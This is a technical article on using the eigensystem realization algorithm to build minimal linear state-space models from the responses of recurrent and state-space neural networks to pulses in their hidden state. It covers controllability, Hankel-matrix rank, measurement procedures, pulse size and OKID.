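# The eigensystem realization algorithm applied to hidden-state impulse responses of neural networks

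## Linear state-space models, Markov parameters and minimal realizations

The eigensystem realization algorithm (ERA) builds a small linear model of a system from its recorded responses to short pulses. Engineers at NASA introduced it in the 1980s for vibration tests of spacecraft structures. The method also applies to recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next and update it as each input arrives. An experimenter changes the hidden state at one step, lets the network run on, and records how much the later outputs differ from those of an unperturbed run. ERA then uses these differences to build a model with only a few variables.

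A hidden state can have thousands of entries, and some changes to it never affect the outputs. In the 1960s, control theorists worked out how to determine, for linear systems, which changes can affect the outputs and how few variables are needed to describe their effect. ERA is based on their results.

### The linear model and its pulse responses

A recurrent network has an update rule and a readout:

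h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), y(t) = G(h(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state, a vector of n numbers, x(t) is the input at step t, and y(t) is the vector of p outputs. State-space networks, a family of sequence models whose update is linear in the hidden state, fit the same form. The linear time-invariant model puts fixed matrices in place of the functions F and G:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C h(t)

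The n-by-n matrix A advances the state by one step, the n-by-m matrix B feeds the m inputs u(t) into the state, and the p-by-n matrix C computes the p outputs from the state. "Linear" means that a weighted sum of inputs produces the same weighted sum of responses, and "time-invariant" means that the response to an input does not depend on when the input arrives. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) adds a matrix D for inputs that act on the outputs directly. D is not needed here because perturbations of a hidden state affect the outputs only through the state. Trained networks are generally nonlinear, so such a model can at best approximate their response to small perturbations.

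The perturbations enter through an injection matrix E, whose m columns are the hidden-state directions that the experimenter perturbs. E plays the part of B. Suppose that two runs of the linear model receive identical inputs, but that at step 0 their hidden states differ by one column e of E. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the inputs. The difference between the hidden states is e at step 0, A e at step 1 and A^k e at step k, so the outputs differ by C A^k e. Doing this for every column of E gives the matrix

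Y_k = C A^k E, for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

These matrices are the Markov parameters. The entry in row i and column j of Y_k is how much output i changes k steps after a pulse of size one in direction j. Together the matrices determine the response to any series of perturbations through E, because in a linear model the effects of separate pulses add up.

Juang and Pappa presented ERA in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Identification and Control of Flexible Space Structures* (1985). Their paper covers responses to an actuator's pulse and also the free vibration of structures that start from a chosen initial state. In the free-vibration case, the responses are C A^k B, where B is the matrix of initial states instead of the influence of an actuator. A perturbation written into a hidden state is an initial state in this sense.

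There are two conventions for numbering the Markov parameters. De Schutter writes G_k = C A^(k-1) B, because an input that arrives at step 0 first appears in the state at step 1. *Mathematical Correlation of Modal Parameter Identification Methods via System Realization Theory* (Juang, 1986) starts the sequence at Y(0) = CB. Juang's numbering suits hidden-state pulses, since a perturbation already in the state affects the output at the same step.

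### Directions that pulses reach and directions that affect the outputs

A toy network with four hidden units illustrates the next definitions. At each step, units 1 to 4 multiply their own values by 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, so A is diagonal. The pulse adds 1 to units 1, 2 and 3, and the single output is the sum of units 1, 2 and 4. Unit 3 therefore never affects the output, and unit 4 never receives the pulse. Only units 1 and 2 contribute to the responses, which are Y_k = 0.9^k + 0.5^k, or 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and so on.

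Controllability concerns what pulses can do to the state. The controllability matrix sets side by side the directions that a pulse occupies at successive steps:

K_s = [E, AE, A²E, ..., A^(s-1)E]

The columns of the controllability matrix span the controllable subspace once s is large enough, and s = n always suffices, because by the Cayley-Hamilton theorem every higher power of A is a linear combination of the first n powers. If the columns span the whole state space, the model is controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can steer it from any state to any other. In the toy network the controllable subspace has dimension 3, since no pulse reaches unit 4.

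The observability matrix O_r stacks the blocks C, CA, CA², ..., CA^(r-1), so that O_r times a state vector lists the outputs that follow from that state over r steps. The unobservable subspace consists of the directions that O_r maps to zero for every r. Perturbing the state along one of these directions never changes any output. The orthogonal complement, which is the row space of O_r for large enough r, is the observable subspace. If there are no unobservable directions, the model is observable, and an experimenter can reconstruct the initial state from the inputs and outputs. The toy network's observable subspace is three-dimensional and excludes unit 3.

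Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, combined the two ideas by proving that suitable coordinates split the state of any linear system into four parts, according to whether the inputs can control each part and whether the outputs reveal it. The impulse response depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. In the toy network that part consists of units 1 and 2, so two variables are enough to reproduce every impulse response.

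Such a split is rarely visible in the original variables. One of Kalman's examples is a circuit with a matched inductor and capacitor, whose state consists of a magnetic flux and an electric charge. The split appears in their sum and difference, one of which is controllable but unobservable and the other observable but uncontrollable. Because neither is both controllable and observable, a circuit that starts at rest behaves at its terminals like a plain resistor, although it has two state variables. Another example has four state variables, two inputs and one output. Each of the four parts contains one variable, and a single variable produces the entire impulse response. A trained network mixes directions across its units in the same way, so inspecting units one at a time will usually not reveal the split.

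This is a limitation for anyone who wants to know the whole network, because a perturbation could grow without limit in an unobservable direction without appearing in any record of outputs. De Schutter makes the same point about engineering systems, where an input-output description can miss unstable internal behaviour.

The responses also depend on the choice of E. If an experimenter perturbs every hidden unit separately, E is the identity matrix, every direction is controllable, and only observability limits what the responses contain. If the experimenter perturbs only a few chosen directions, the responses contain only the effects of those perturbations.

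Subspaces show whether the input can excite a state direction or whether that direction can affect the output, and Gramians measure how strongly. Over s steps the controllability Gramian is W_c = K_s K_s^T, where the superscript T denotes the transpose, and it is large along directions that pulses excite strongly. The observability Gramian over r steps is W_o = O_r^T O_r. A state perturbation v changes the output, and the squared changes over those r steps sum to v^T W_o v. In the toy network over a long horizon, this sum is about 5.3 for a perturbation of size 1 in unit 1, about 1.3 for the same perturbation in unit 2, and zero in unit 3.

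### The block-Hankel matrix and its rank

An experimenter who has only the responses does not know A and C, and so cannot compute any of these matrices directly. The block-Hankel matrix gets around the difficulty. It arranges the Markov parameters in r block rows and s block columns, so that with i and j counted from zero, block (i, j) is Y_(i+j):

H(0) = [Y_0, Y_1, ..., Y_(s-1); Y_1, Y_2, ..., Y_s; ... ; Y_(r-1), Y_r, ..., Y_(r+s-2)]

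Semicolons separate the block rows, and r and s are the Hankel depth. A shifted matrix H(1) has the same layout but begins at Y_1, so building both matrices takes r + s Markov parameters.

The structure follows from one line of algebra. Block (i, j) of H(0) is C A^(i+j) E, which is the product of C A^i and A^j E. The factor C A^i is block i of the observability matrix, and A^j E is block j of the controllability matrix. Hence

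H(0) = O_r K_s and H(1) = O_r A K_s

K_s maps past pulses to the present state, and O_r maps the present state to future outputs. The pulses affect these outputs only through the state, so the rank of H(0), its number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed the number of state variables.

The rank of the Hankel matrix is smaller than the state dimension whenever some of the state is uncontrollable or unobservable. Removing those parts leaves a model with d state variables and the same Markov parameters. When r and s are both at least d, the observability matrix of this model has d independent columns and its controllability matrix has d independent rows, so their product, the Hankel matrix, has rank d. No model with fewer state variables could reproduce the responses, because its Hankel matrix would have a lower rank. The rank of a sufficiently large Hankel matrix is therefore the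 minimal model order. A realization is any triple of matrices that reproduces the given Markov parameters, and a minimal realization is one of minimal order. By Kalman's theorem, a realization is minimal if and only if it is both controllable and observable.

The toy network confirms this. With r = s = 1, the Hankel matrix is the single number 2 and has rank 1. With r = s = 2, it is [2, 1.4; 1.4, 1.06], which has determinant 0.16 and therefore rank 2. Larger Hankel matrices also have rank 2, even though O_r and K_s each reach rank 3.

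When d is unknown, a natural test is to enlarge the Hankel matrix until its rank stops growing, but the rank can pause before it reaches d. For example, a network that stores a perturbation for two steps, outputs it once and then retains no trace of it has responses 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ... With r = s = 1 the Hankel matrix has rank 0, and adding a single row or a single column leaves the rank at 0. The 3-by-3 matrix has rank 3, the true order. The exact criterion, due to the control theorist Leonard Silverman and restated by Bensoussan, Gelir and colleagues (2020) in *Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems and Machine Learning*, is that a realization exists if and only if, for some depth, the rank stays the same after adding one more block row and any number of further block columns. A finite recording cannot confirm this for every number of columns. De Schutter accordingly warns that a model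 which fits a finite set of Markov parameters need not fit the ones that come after.

Noise in measured data makes almost any Hankel matrix full rank. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is useful here because it shows how much each direction contributes to the matrix, as well as the rank. It factors H(0) as U Σ V^T, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, which are nonnegative and in decreasing order. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, and directions with small singular values contribute little. For the toy network with r = s = 3, the singular values are about 3.64, 0.14 and 0. Errors of 0.1 in the measured responses could be enough to hide the second variable.

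Since H(0) = O_r K_s, the squared singular values of H(0) are the nonzero eigenvalues of W_c W_o, the product of the Gramians. A state direction has a large singular value only if pulses excite it and the outputs respond to it. These singular values are finite-horizon versions of the Hankel singular values in control theory, for which both horizons are infinite.

### Many realizations of the same responses

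The responses determine the number of variables in a minimal model, but not the variables themselves. If R is any invertible d-by-d matrix and a new state z is defined by h = R z, the matrices A, E and C become R^-1 A R, R^-1 E and C R. Every R cancels with its inverse in the product C A^k E, so the responses stay the same. Conversely, any two minimal realizations of the same Markov parameters differ only by such a change of coordinates, and De Schutter adds that the matrix R relating them is unique.

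For the toy network, one minimal realization keeps units 1 and 2, with A = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5], E = [1; 1] and C = [1, 1]. Another is A = [0, 1; -0.45, 1.4], E = [2; 1.4] and C = [1, 0]. Both produce the same Markov parameters, starting with 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854, and both versions of A have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Juang points out that all minimal realizations of a system have the same eigenvalues, which are properties of the system itself. The individual matrix entries depend on the choice of state coordinates, as do the Gramians. Rescaling a state variable changes both Gramians but not the eigenvalues of their product.

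A minimal model of a network's responses can therefore show that two modes of behaviour exist and how fast each decays, but identifying the hidden units or directions that carry them requires further information about the hidden state.

### From Ho and Kalman to ERA

In the early 1960s Elmer Gilbert and Rudolf Kalman each gave methods for finding minimal state-space models from a transfer function (a description of inputs and outputs by frequency). B. L. Ho and Kalman then used the Hankel matrix to find such models from the Markov parameters. De Schutter reports that Silverman, as well as Dante Youla and Plinio Tissi, independently developed the use of Hankel matrices. The Ho-Kalman construction assumes noise-free data. In *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data*, Tether (1970) addressed the case where only finitely many Markov parameters are known,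 and allowed for the unknown system to be infinite-dimensional or nonlinear. Paul Zeiger and Julia McEwen introduced the SVD to handle noisy data, and Sun-Yuan Kung used it to decide how many state variables to keep.

NASA was planning space stations, platforms and large antennas, and its engineers needed to estimate the vibration frequencies and damping rates of flexible structures from noisy tests. Juang and Pappa, at NASA's Langley Research Center, developed ERA by adapting the Ho-Kalman approach to this purpose. In a 1986 report, Juang described the aim as having changed from reproducing the noisy record exactly to giving a smoothed version of it that represents the underlying linear dynamics.

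Juang and Pappa's workshop paper in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory volume includes a noise-free simulation that illustrates the rank argument. The structure had ten state variables, one sensor and one initial state. From a 90-by-90 Hankel matrix they obtained ten singular values between about 50 and 5.5, and treated the other eighty as zero. The ten-variable model recovered the structure's eigenvalues to nearly the precision of the computer. They then changed the structure so that two of its five vibration modes had the same frequency and damping. With one sensor and one initial state, the rank fell to eight and the repeated mode was missing from the model. Likewise, in a linear network with one injection direction and one output, the responses of two separate hidden-state modes merge into one if the modes share an eigenvalue.

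## Measuring a network's response to a pulse in its hidden state

Engineers who test a spacecraft in orbit can only approximate a pulse, because thrusters and reaction wheels act for a finite time and valves add a delay. Yamaguchi and Kida (2001), in *System Identification Experiments of Large Space Structures*, therefore adapted ERA to rectangular inputs. In a neural network, however, a program can write any vector into the hidden state between two operations, so the measurement can follow the definition of the Markov parameters almost literally.

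### The procedure

For each column e_j of the injection matrix E, the experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a chosen input sequence. Store its outputs and its hidden state at the step t0 selected for the pulse. This is the baseline run, and one baseline run serves for all columns.
2. Restore the stored hidden state and add ε e_j to it, where the number ε is the pulse size.
3. Let the network run on from there with the same inputs as before, and record the outputs at steps t0, t0+1, t0+2 and so on.
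4. Subtract the baseline outputs and divide by ε. The difference at step t0+k is column j of the estimate of Y_k.

The recording lasts r+s steps, enough to fill H(0) and H(1). The experiment consists of one baseline run and m perturbed runs, which a computer can process as a batch.

The run with the pulse and the baseline run must receive identical inputs. A language model that generates text receives its own last word as its next input, so a pulse that changes one word also changes every later input. Feeding the baseline's words to both runs avoids this. The experimenter also switches off random elements such as dropout, or uses the same random numbers in both runs. *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes a perturbation experiment on a network trained to produce a handwritten digit after a spoken utterance. The simulations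 omitted noise to isolate the effect of the pulse.

The pulses in that experiment lasted 25 milliseconds. If a pulse continues for w steps and ends at step 0, a linear model's responses are C A^k (I + A + ... + A^(w-1)) E. The algorithm can still recover the eigenvalues of A, but the injection matrix in the recovered model represents E without correction only if the pulse lasts one step. Yamaguchi and Kida's correction for rectangular inputs adjusts the input or output matrix without changing the estimate of A.

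To see why the procedure yields C A^k E, let δ(k) be the difference between the perturbed and baseline hidden states k steps after the pulse, so that δ(0) = ε e_j. Subtracting one update from the other and expanding F around the baseline state h° gives

δ(k+1) = F(h° + δ(k), x) - F(h°, x) = A_k δ(k) + terms of order |δ(k)|²

where A_k is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the hidden state. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses this kind of expansion around the unperturbed run to estimate how input noise affects a trained recurrent network. The outputs differ by C_k δ(k) to first order, where C_k is the Jacobian of the readout G. Now suppose that the inputs are constant and that the hidden state has settled at a fixed point. Every A_k is then the same matrix A and every C_k the same matrix C, so the measured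 response approaches C A^k e_j as ε shrinks. Doing this for all columns gives Y_k = C A^k E. On a moving baseline, a product of different Jacobians takes the place of A^k, and the next section examines when such responses still form a Hankel matrix.

### The step at which the response begins

The procedure writes the pulse after the network has computed h(t0) but before the readout computes y(t0). This order matches the earlier numbering, in which the first Markov parameter is Y_0 = C E. *Reduced order models for control of fluids using the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm* (Ma, Ahuja and Rowley, 2009) also begins its sequence with the product of the output and input matrices.

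A program can easily miss the first response, C E. Many library functions process a stretch of input and return the final hidden state after computing the output at that step. Editing the returned state changes only later outputs, so the first recorded response is C A E. In the toy network of the previous section, the correct responses are 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. Without the 2, ERA would still find the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, but it would give the two modes starting strengths of 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. It would also miss any direction that the network reads out once and then erases. The opposite mistake is to put a spurious zero in front of the 2. The Hankel matrix then has rank 3, and the model gains a third variable with eigenvalue zero that only delays the response.

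Control software may use the numbering in *Fault Estimation Filter Design with Guaranteed Stability Using Markov Parameters* (2017), where D, the matrix for direct feedthrough from input to output, comes first and the terms C A^(i-1) B follow. If an experimenter passes Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, ... to software with this convention, the program will treat C E as D and leave it out of the Hankel matrix. The resulting model may fit the outputs perfectly, but part of the hidden state's effect appears as direct feedthrough, and the input matrix represents A E instead of E. Placing a block of zeros before Y_0, in the position of D, corrects this.

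Published formulas also contain errors of this kind. *Advantages of OKID-ERA Identification in Control Systems* (Yapur, 2022) gives the identity matrix as the response at the step of the pulse, but its model has no direct term, so that response would be zero. When the readout is a weight matrix, an experimenter can check the timing by multiplying that matrix by E, which should give the measured Y_0, apart from rounding error.

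### Choosing the outputs

The natural outputs of a language model are its logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A pulse may shift all the logits together, and ERA could then use a state variable to represent this shift even though it doesn't affect the predictions. Subtracting the mean across logits from each response removes the shift. For example, a response of (1.3, 1.0, 1.0) over three tokens becomes (0.2, -0.1, -0.1). The subtraction is the same linear operation at every step, so it changes C to another fixed matrix and the responses keep the form C A^k E.

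Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the log-probabilities unchanged. To first order, the log-probability response is the logit response minus its average over tokens, weighted by their baseline probabilities. Those probabilities change with the baseline prediction, so the effective C may vary from step to step even if the readout weights are constant. Mean-centred logits are therefore safer for fitting a time-invariant model, whereas log-probabilities are closer to what the training loss measures. A third choice is a task readout, such as the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, which also cancels a uniform shift. A readout with few outputs keeps the matrices small, but it makes any hidden-state direction that affects only the omitted outputs unobservable.

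A vocabulary can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and each one adds a row to every Markov parameter. Ma and colleagues reduce the number of rows for systems with many outputs. They find the leading principal directions of the measured responses, stack them as the columns of a matrix Θ, and replace each Y_k with Θ^T Y_k. They use the same Θ at every step, which preserves the Hankel structure.

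### What counts as the full state

Restoring the hidden state in step 2 means restoring everything that the network carries to the next step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design, has two such vectors. It computes them as

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t-1) + i ⊙ g, h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and f, i, o and g depend on the input x(t) and on h(t-1). The next step needs both c(t) and h(t), so the full state is the two vectors joined together. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) examines an LSTM with 600 cell-state units per layer, which by this count has 1,200 state variables per layer. In a network with several layers, the full state includes the vectors of all of them. Some state-space networks also keep a short buffer of recent inputs, and this buffer belongs to the state too.

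The columns of E can perturb h, c or both. If the network has already computed h(t0), a pulse in c(t0) alone cannot affect y(t0), because the readout uses only h. The corresponding column of Y_0 is then correctly zero and should stay in the record. The same is true of a pulse in a lower layer if the network has already computed the layers above it for that step.

### How large the pulse should be

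Let f(ε) be one output k steps after a pulse of size ε. The desired response is the slope f'(0). The procedure estimates it as

[f(ε) - f(0)] / ε = f'(0) + ε f''(0)/2 + ...

A second perturbed run, with a pulse of -ε, allows a central difference:

[f(ε) - f(-ε)] / (2ε) = f'(0) + ε² f'''(0)/6 + ...

The even-order terms of the Taylor expansion are equal in the two runs and cancel, so the truncation error is much smaller for small pulses. This method requires twice as many perturbed runs.

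Making ε very small does not help, because computers round numbers. Let u be the rounding unit, the largest relative error from rounding a number to the nearest one that the format can store. Subtracting two nearly equal outputs leaves an error of about u|f|, which the division by ε then magnifies. The total error of a central difference is roughly

ε² |f'''|/6 + u |f|/ε

and is smallest at ε = (3u |f|/|f'''|)^(1/3). If distances are in units of the typical size of the hidden state, and f and its third derivative are of similar size in those units, the best step is near the cube root of u. The error at this step is of the order of u^(2/3).

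| Number format | Rounding unit u | Relative step u^(1/3) | Typical relative error u^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 0.000005 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 0.004 | 0.000015 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.16 | 0.025 |

*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives a step of about 10^-5 for double precision (float64), which is within a factor of about two of the table's value. Some works use the machine epsilon in place of u. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026), on physics-informed neural networks, defines machine epsilon as the gap between 1 and the next larger number, which is twice the rounding unit u. Using machine epsilon instead of u changes the recommended step by only 26 percent. For one-sided differences, the best step is near the square root of u, and the error is of the same order, about 0.06 in bfloat16.

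Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in the training of large networks, is a poor choice for this measurement. Near 10, the logits it can store are 0.0625 apart, so a small response may disappear. Rounding affects the pulse as well as the outputs, as *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021) explains for finite differences in general. If a hidden unit has the value 1, the next value that bfloat16 can store is 1.0078. Adding 0.01 therefore gives 1.0078, and dividing the change in output by 0.01 makes the response 22 percent too small. Adding 0.003 has no effect. The experimenter can avoid most of these errors by converting the network to float32 before the measurement, which leaves its weights unchanged. Saving the hidden state after adding the pulse also helps, because the actual change is then known.

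Other sources of noise favour larger pulses. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* replaces the rounding unit in this argument with the noise amplitude σ, so the best step scales as σ^(1/3). Rounding errors that accumulate over many layers have a similar effect. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) balances truncation error against rounding error in the same way when taking central differences of large networks' gradients. Noise also matters more at later steps. If a response has decayed to 1 percent of its initial size while the noise has stayed constant, the relative error is a hundred times larger.

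Too large a pulse can give a poor estimate of the slope, even in a network with one hidden unit. Let h(t+1) = tanh(0.9 h(t)), let the output be h, and let the baseline stay at the fixed point h = 0, where the true slope is 0.9. A pulse of 0.1 produces a one-step response, divided by the pulse size, of tanh(0.09)/0.1 = 0.898. A pulse of 1 gives 0.716, because it pushes the unit into the range where tanh flattens. Central differences give the same two numbers, because tanh is an odd function and has no even-order terms at zero to cancel. They do help when the baseline value is 0.5 as the pulse arrives. The true slope there is 0.740, and with a pulse of 0.1, a one-sided difference gives 0.711 and a central difference gives 0.739.

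At h = 0, the larger pulse also distorts the shape of the response over time. The response takes the values 1, 0.716, 0.568 and 0.471. The ratio of each value to the one before rises from 0.716 to 0.793 and then 0.829, and approaches 0.9 only once the perturbation is small. No single eigenvalue produces this sequence, so ERA would either add variables that the local dynamics do not have or find a decay that is too fast.

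Since |f'''| is usually unknown, the cube-root rule is only a starting point. An experimenter can repeat the measurement with several pulse sizes and look for a range in which the response divided by ε stays constant. *Experimental Feed-Forward Control of the Backwards-Facing Step Flow* (2014) reports such a test on a real fluid flow, in which the response was proportional to the impulse's amplitude. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) automates the search by bisection. It also describes an older rule by Stepleman and Winarsky, which keeps reducing the central-difference step as long as successive estimates get closer together.

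### Finite pulses and exact derivatives

Automatic differentiation can measure the response without requiring a pulse size. In forward mode, the program starts with δ(0) = e_j and multiplies δ by the Jacobian A_k at each step, alongside the baseline run. It does this by applying the derivative rule of each operation in turn, without constructing A_k. The output C_k δ(k) equals the limit of the finite-pulse response as ε goes to zero, up to rounding error. One pass gives one column of every Markov parameter and takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary run.

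Fluid dynamicists use an equivalent method. *Mean resolvent operator of statistically steady flows* (2022) describes a nonlinear simulation of a periodic flow together with a linear simulation of a perturbation to it. The initial perturbation was set to the shape of the actuator, which had the effect of an impulse. The simulations ran for more than 1,000 time units, and the impulse responses never decayed. Derivatives are particularly useful for such long responses because they avoid subtracting nearly equal outputs. They also remain linear when a perturbation grows, whereas a finite pulse would eventually grow too large for the linear approximation.

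Finite pulses require only the ability to run the network and edit its state, so they also work with compiled or quantized code (which stores numbers in very few bits) for which no derivative rules are available. They also remain informative where the derivative is misleading. A hard threshold has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but a pulse that crosses the threshold changes the output. A ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, has a kink at zero, and the derivative describes only one side of it.

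Finite pulses also show the range over which the linear description holds. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) is about networks trained to recognise strings that follow simple rules. Their hidden states form clusters, each acting like one state of a finite-state machine. After a perturbation around a cluster, the network returned to its expected activity within a few steps, even when some units started outside their normal range of -1 to 1. Derivatives at one point in a cluster could show that small perturbations decay, but not how large a perturbation the network can recover from. A pulse that moved the state to another cluster could alter the outputs for much longer.

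Where the software supports them, forward-mode derivatives are better data than finite pulses for using ERA to model the dynamics near the baseline. Finite pulses can then test whether the model still holds for perturbations of the size the experimenter cares about.

### Least squares with random perturbations

If a network is deterministic and can be reset and replayed, the experimenter can get every Markov parameter directly from separate pulses or derivatives, without statistical estimation. Estimation becomes useful when the network has noise that cannot be switched off, when it runs on hardware that cannot return to an earlier state, or when the only data are an existing recording of a continuously perturbed run.

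If resetting is possible but the outputs are noisy, the experimenter can perturb all m directions at once. In run i, the pulse is E u_i, where u_i is a random vector of m pulse sizes. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the vectors u_i, and let Δ_k contain the output changes k steps later, one column per run. The least-squares estimate is

Y_k ≈ Δ_k U^T (U U^T)^-1

which requires at least m runs with linearly independent pulses. Every run now contributes to the estimate of every column. With N runs, entries of ±ε and orthogonal rows in U, the noise variance is m times smaller than if the experimenter divided the same N runs among single-direction pulses of size ε. The combined pulses are larger, however. If the columns of E are orthonormal, a combined pulse is longer by a factor of √m, and after shrinking it to the length of a single pulse the two designs are equally precise. Nonlinearity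 therefore limits the benefit.

When resetting is impossible, the experimenter can add a new random perturbation E u(t) at every step of one long run. Let ỹ(t) be the output minus its baseline value, which is constant if the baseline is a fixed point. In a linear model that starts from the baseline, the effects add up to

ỹ(t) = Y_0 u(t) + Y_1 u(t-1) + ... + Y_t u(0)

In *Identification of Observer/Kalman Filter Markov Parameters*, Juang, Phan and colleagues (1991) analysed this type of equation for vibration tests. With m inputs, a record of L steps gives L equations per output in mL unknown coefficients, so the solution is not unique when m is greater than 1. If the responses are negligible after K steps, only mK coefficients per output remain, and least squares can find them from a record with L greater than mK. The perturbations must be varied enough, since simple sine waves make the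 equations ill-conditioned.

Slowly decaying modes make K large. A mode with eigenvalue 0.99 takes 458 steps to decay to 1 percent of its initial size. With 20 injection directions, each output then has more than 9,000 coefficients.

### Observer/Kalman filter identification

Juang and colleagues avoid these long responses with a method called observer/Kalman filter identification (OKID), which uses past outputs as well as past inputs. To apply it to a hidden state, let δ(t) be the deviation from the baseline just before the perturbation at step t. Then

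δ(t+1) = A δ(t) + B u(t), ỹ(t) = C δ(t) + D u(t), with B = A E and D = C E

D is not zero here because δ(t) excludes the perturbation that arrives at step t. The sequence D, CB, CAB and so on is therefore exactly Y_0, Y_1, Y_2 and so on, and the Hankel matrix should begin with D. Adding and subtracting M ỹ(t), where M is any n-by-p matrix, gives

δ(t+1) = (A + MC) δ(t) + (B + MD) u(t) - M ỹ(t)

The dynamics are the same, but this is now the equation of an observer, a system that estimates the state from inputs and outputs. Its state matrix is Ā = A + MC. If the model is observable, some choice of M makes all the eigenvalues of Ā zero, so that Ā^q = 0 for some number of steps q. Engineers call this a deadbeat observer. The output then depends on only the last q steps and the current perturbation:

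ỹ(t) = α_0 u(t) + Σ_{j=1..q} [α_j u(t-j) + β_j ỹ(t-j)]

where α_0 = D, α_j = C Ā^(j-1) (B + MD) and β_j = -C Ā^(j-1) M. Least squares estimates the matrices α_j and β_j from the record, without any need to choose M. The Markov parameters then follow one after another:

Y_0 = α_0, Y_k = α_k + Σ_{j=1..k} β_j Y_(k-j)

with α_k and β_k set to zero for k greater than q. The experimenter can continue the calculation for as many steps as the Hankel matrix requires.

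For the toy network, the equation is ỹ(t) = 2u(t) - 1.4u(t-1) + 1.4ỹ(t-1) - 0.45ỹ(t-2). These four coefficients generate 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and all later responses. Recent outputs already reflect the current state, so the equation doesn't need a long list of past perturbations. Juang illustrates this reduction in *An Overview of Recent Advances in System Identification* with flight data from the Hubble Space Telescope. Each experiment produced about 12,000 samples, while the sequence of observer coefficients was several orders of magnitude shorter. The final model had 30 state variables, with seven dominant modes.

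The number of outputs times q must be at least the order of the controllable and observable part of the system. Juang and colleagues advise making q at least four or five times the effective order if the data are noisy and the user also wants an accurate Kalman filter, the optimal observer for noisy data. For a language model, the number of outputs is a greater obstacle because each output's equation has (m + p)q + m coefficients, so the experimenter must first reduce the p logits to a few combinations.

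In a simulation with three masses and springs and 5 percent noise, Juang and colleagues recovered the vibration frequencies to within 0.2 percent. Their damping estimates were off by as much as 28 percent with 1,000 samples but generally improved with more data. Decay rates in a network may be similarly hard to estimate. These errors and any other noise in the Markov parameters would carry over into ERA's results, though data correlations can later reduce some of the noise.

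The relevant test of an OKID model for ERA is to simulate it from the perturbations alone and compare the results with outputs not used in the fit. A close fit to the recorded outputs is not enough, because the observer continually corrects itself with measured outputs and can predict the next output well even if the underlying model is poor. Juang and colleagues mention cases in which this happened. In the Hubble example, the variance of the errors was about a thousand times smaller with the observer's corrections than without them.

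*An Information-State Based Approach to Linear Time Varying System Identification and Control* (2022) also questions the observer-based explanation of OKID's coefficients. In a test on a three-mass spring system with q = 4, OKID recovered the correct Markov parameters and matrices A, B and C. But the observer it identified did not reproduce the fitted coefficients α_j and β_j, and its responses lasted beyond the q steps that the deadbeat assumption allows. The paper derives the equations for the Markov parameters without an observer. The observer's discrepancies matter to an engineer who wants to use it in a controller, but ERA needs only the Markov parameters.

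## When the responses of a nonlinear network form a Hankel matrix

ERA assumes a linear, time-invariant system. *Towards an improved Eigensystem Realization Algorithm for low-error guarantees* (2020), for example, derives the algorithm from such a system's pulse response. The block-Hankel matrix depends on time-invariance because it uses the same Y_k for every pulse that precedes the output by k steps.

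Small pulses or exact derivatives address nonlinearity, but they don't make the response time-invariant. Time invariance requires the Jacobians to stay the same from step to step, which happens only in some networks.

### Networks with constant dynamics

A recurrent network that has settled at a fixed point under a constant input x has the same Jacobians at every step, so its responses form a valid Hankel matrix. If the network settles into a cycle of P steps instead, the experimenter can inject and read once every P steps, and the product of the P Jacobians around the cycle replaces A. Running the network will not reach an unstable fixed point, but a numerical solver can find it by solving F(h, x) = h.

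The resulting model describes one fixed point under one input. In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(0.9 h(t) + x) with x = 0, the fixed point is 0 and a small perturbation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. With x = 0.5, the fixed point is about 0.853 and the factor is 0.245, because the slope of tanh is smaller there. Even a single input can allow several fixed points. The network h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t)) has an unstable one at 0, where small perturbations grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, and stable ones at about ±0.859, where they shrink by a factor of 0.394. No single linear model of the hidden state can cover all three. *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* (Brunton et al., 2016) explains that a finite-dimensional linear system does not admit multiple fixed points, which rules out an exact finite linear model that includes the full state of such a network among its variables.

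A state-space layer with constant matrices is a simpler case, because it needs no fixed point. S4, an early layer of this kind, updates its state by h(t) = A h(t-1) + B x(t) and outputs C h(t). Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe two equivalent ways to compute it, as a recurrence or as a convolution of the input sequence with the kernel

K = (CB, CAB, CA²B, ...)

An input of 1 at a single step adds B to the hidden state. With E = B, the kernel is therefore the sequence of Markov parameters Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, .... An experimenter can compute it from the weights without running the network. The formula holds for pulses of any size and during any input sequence. In S4, each input channel has its own recurrence with N state variables, so a layer with D channels has DN state variables.

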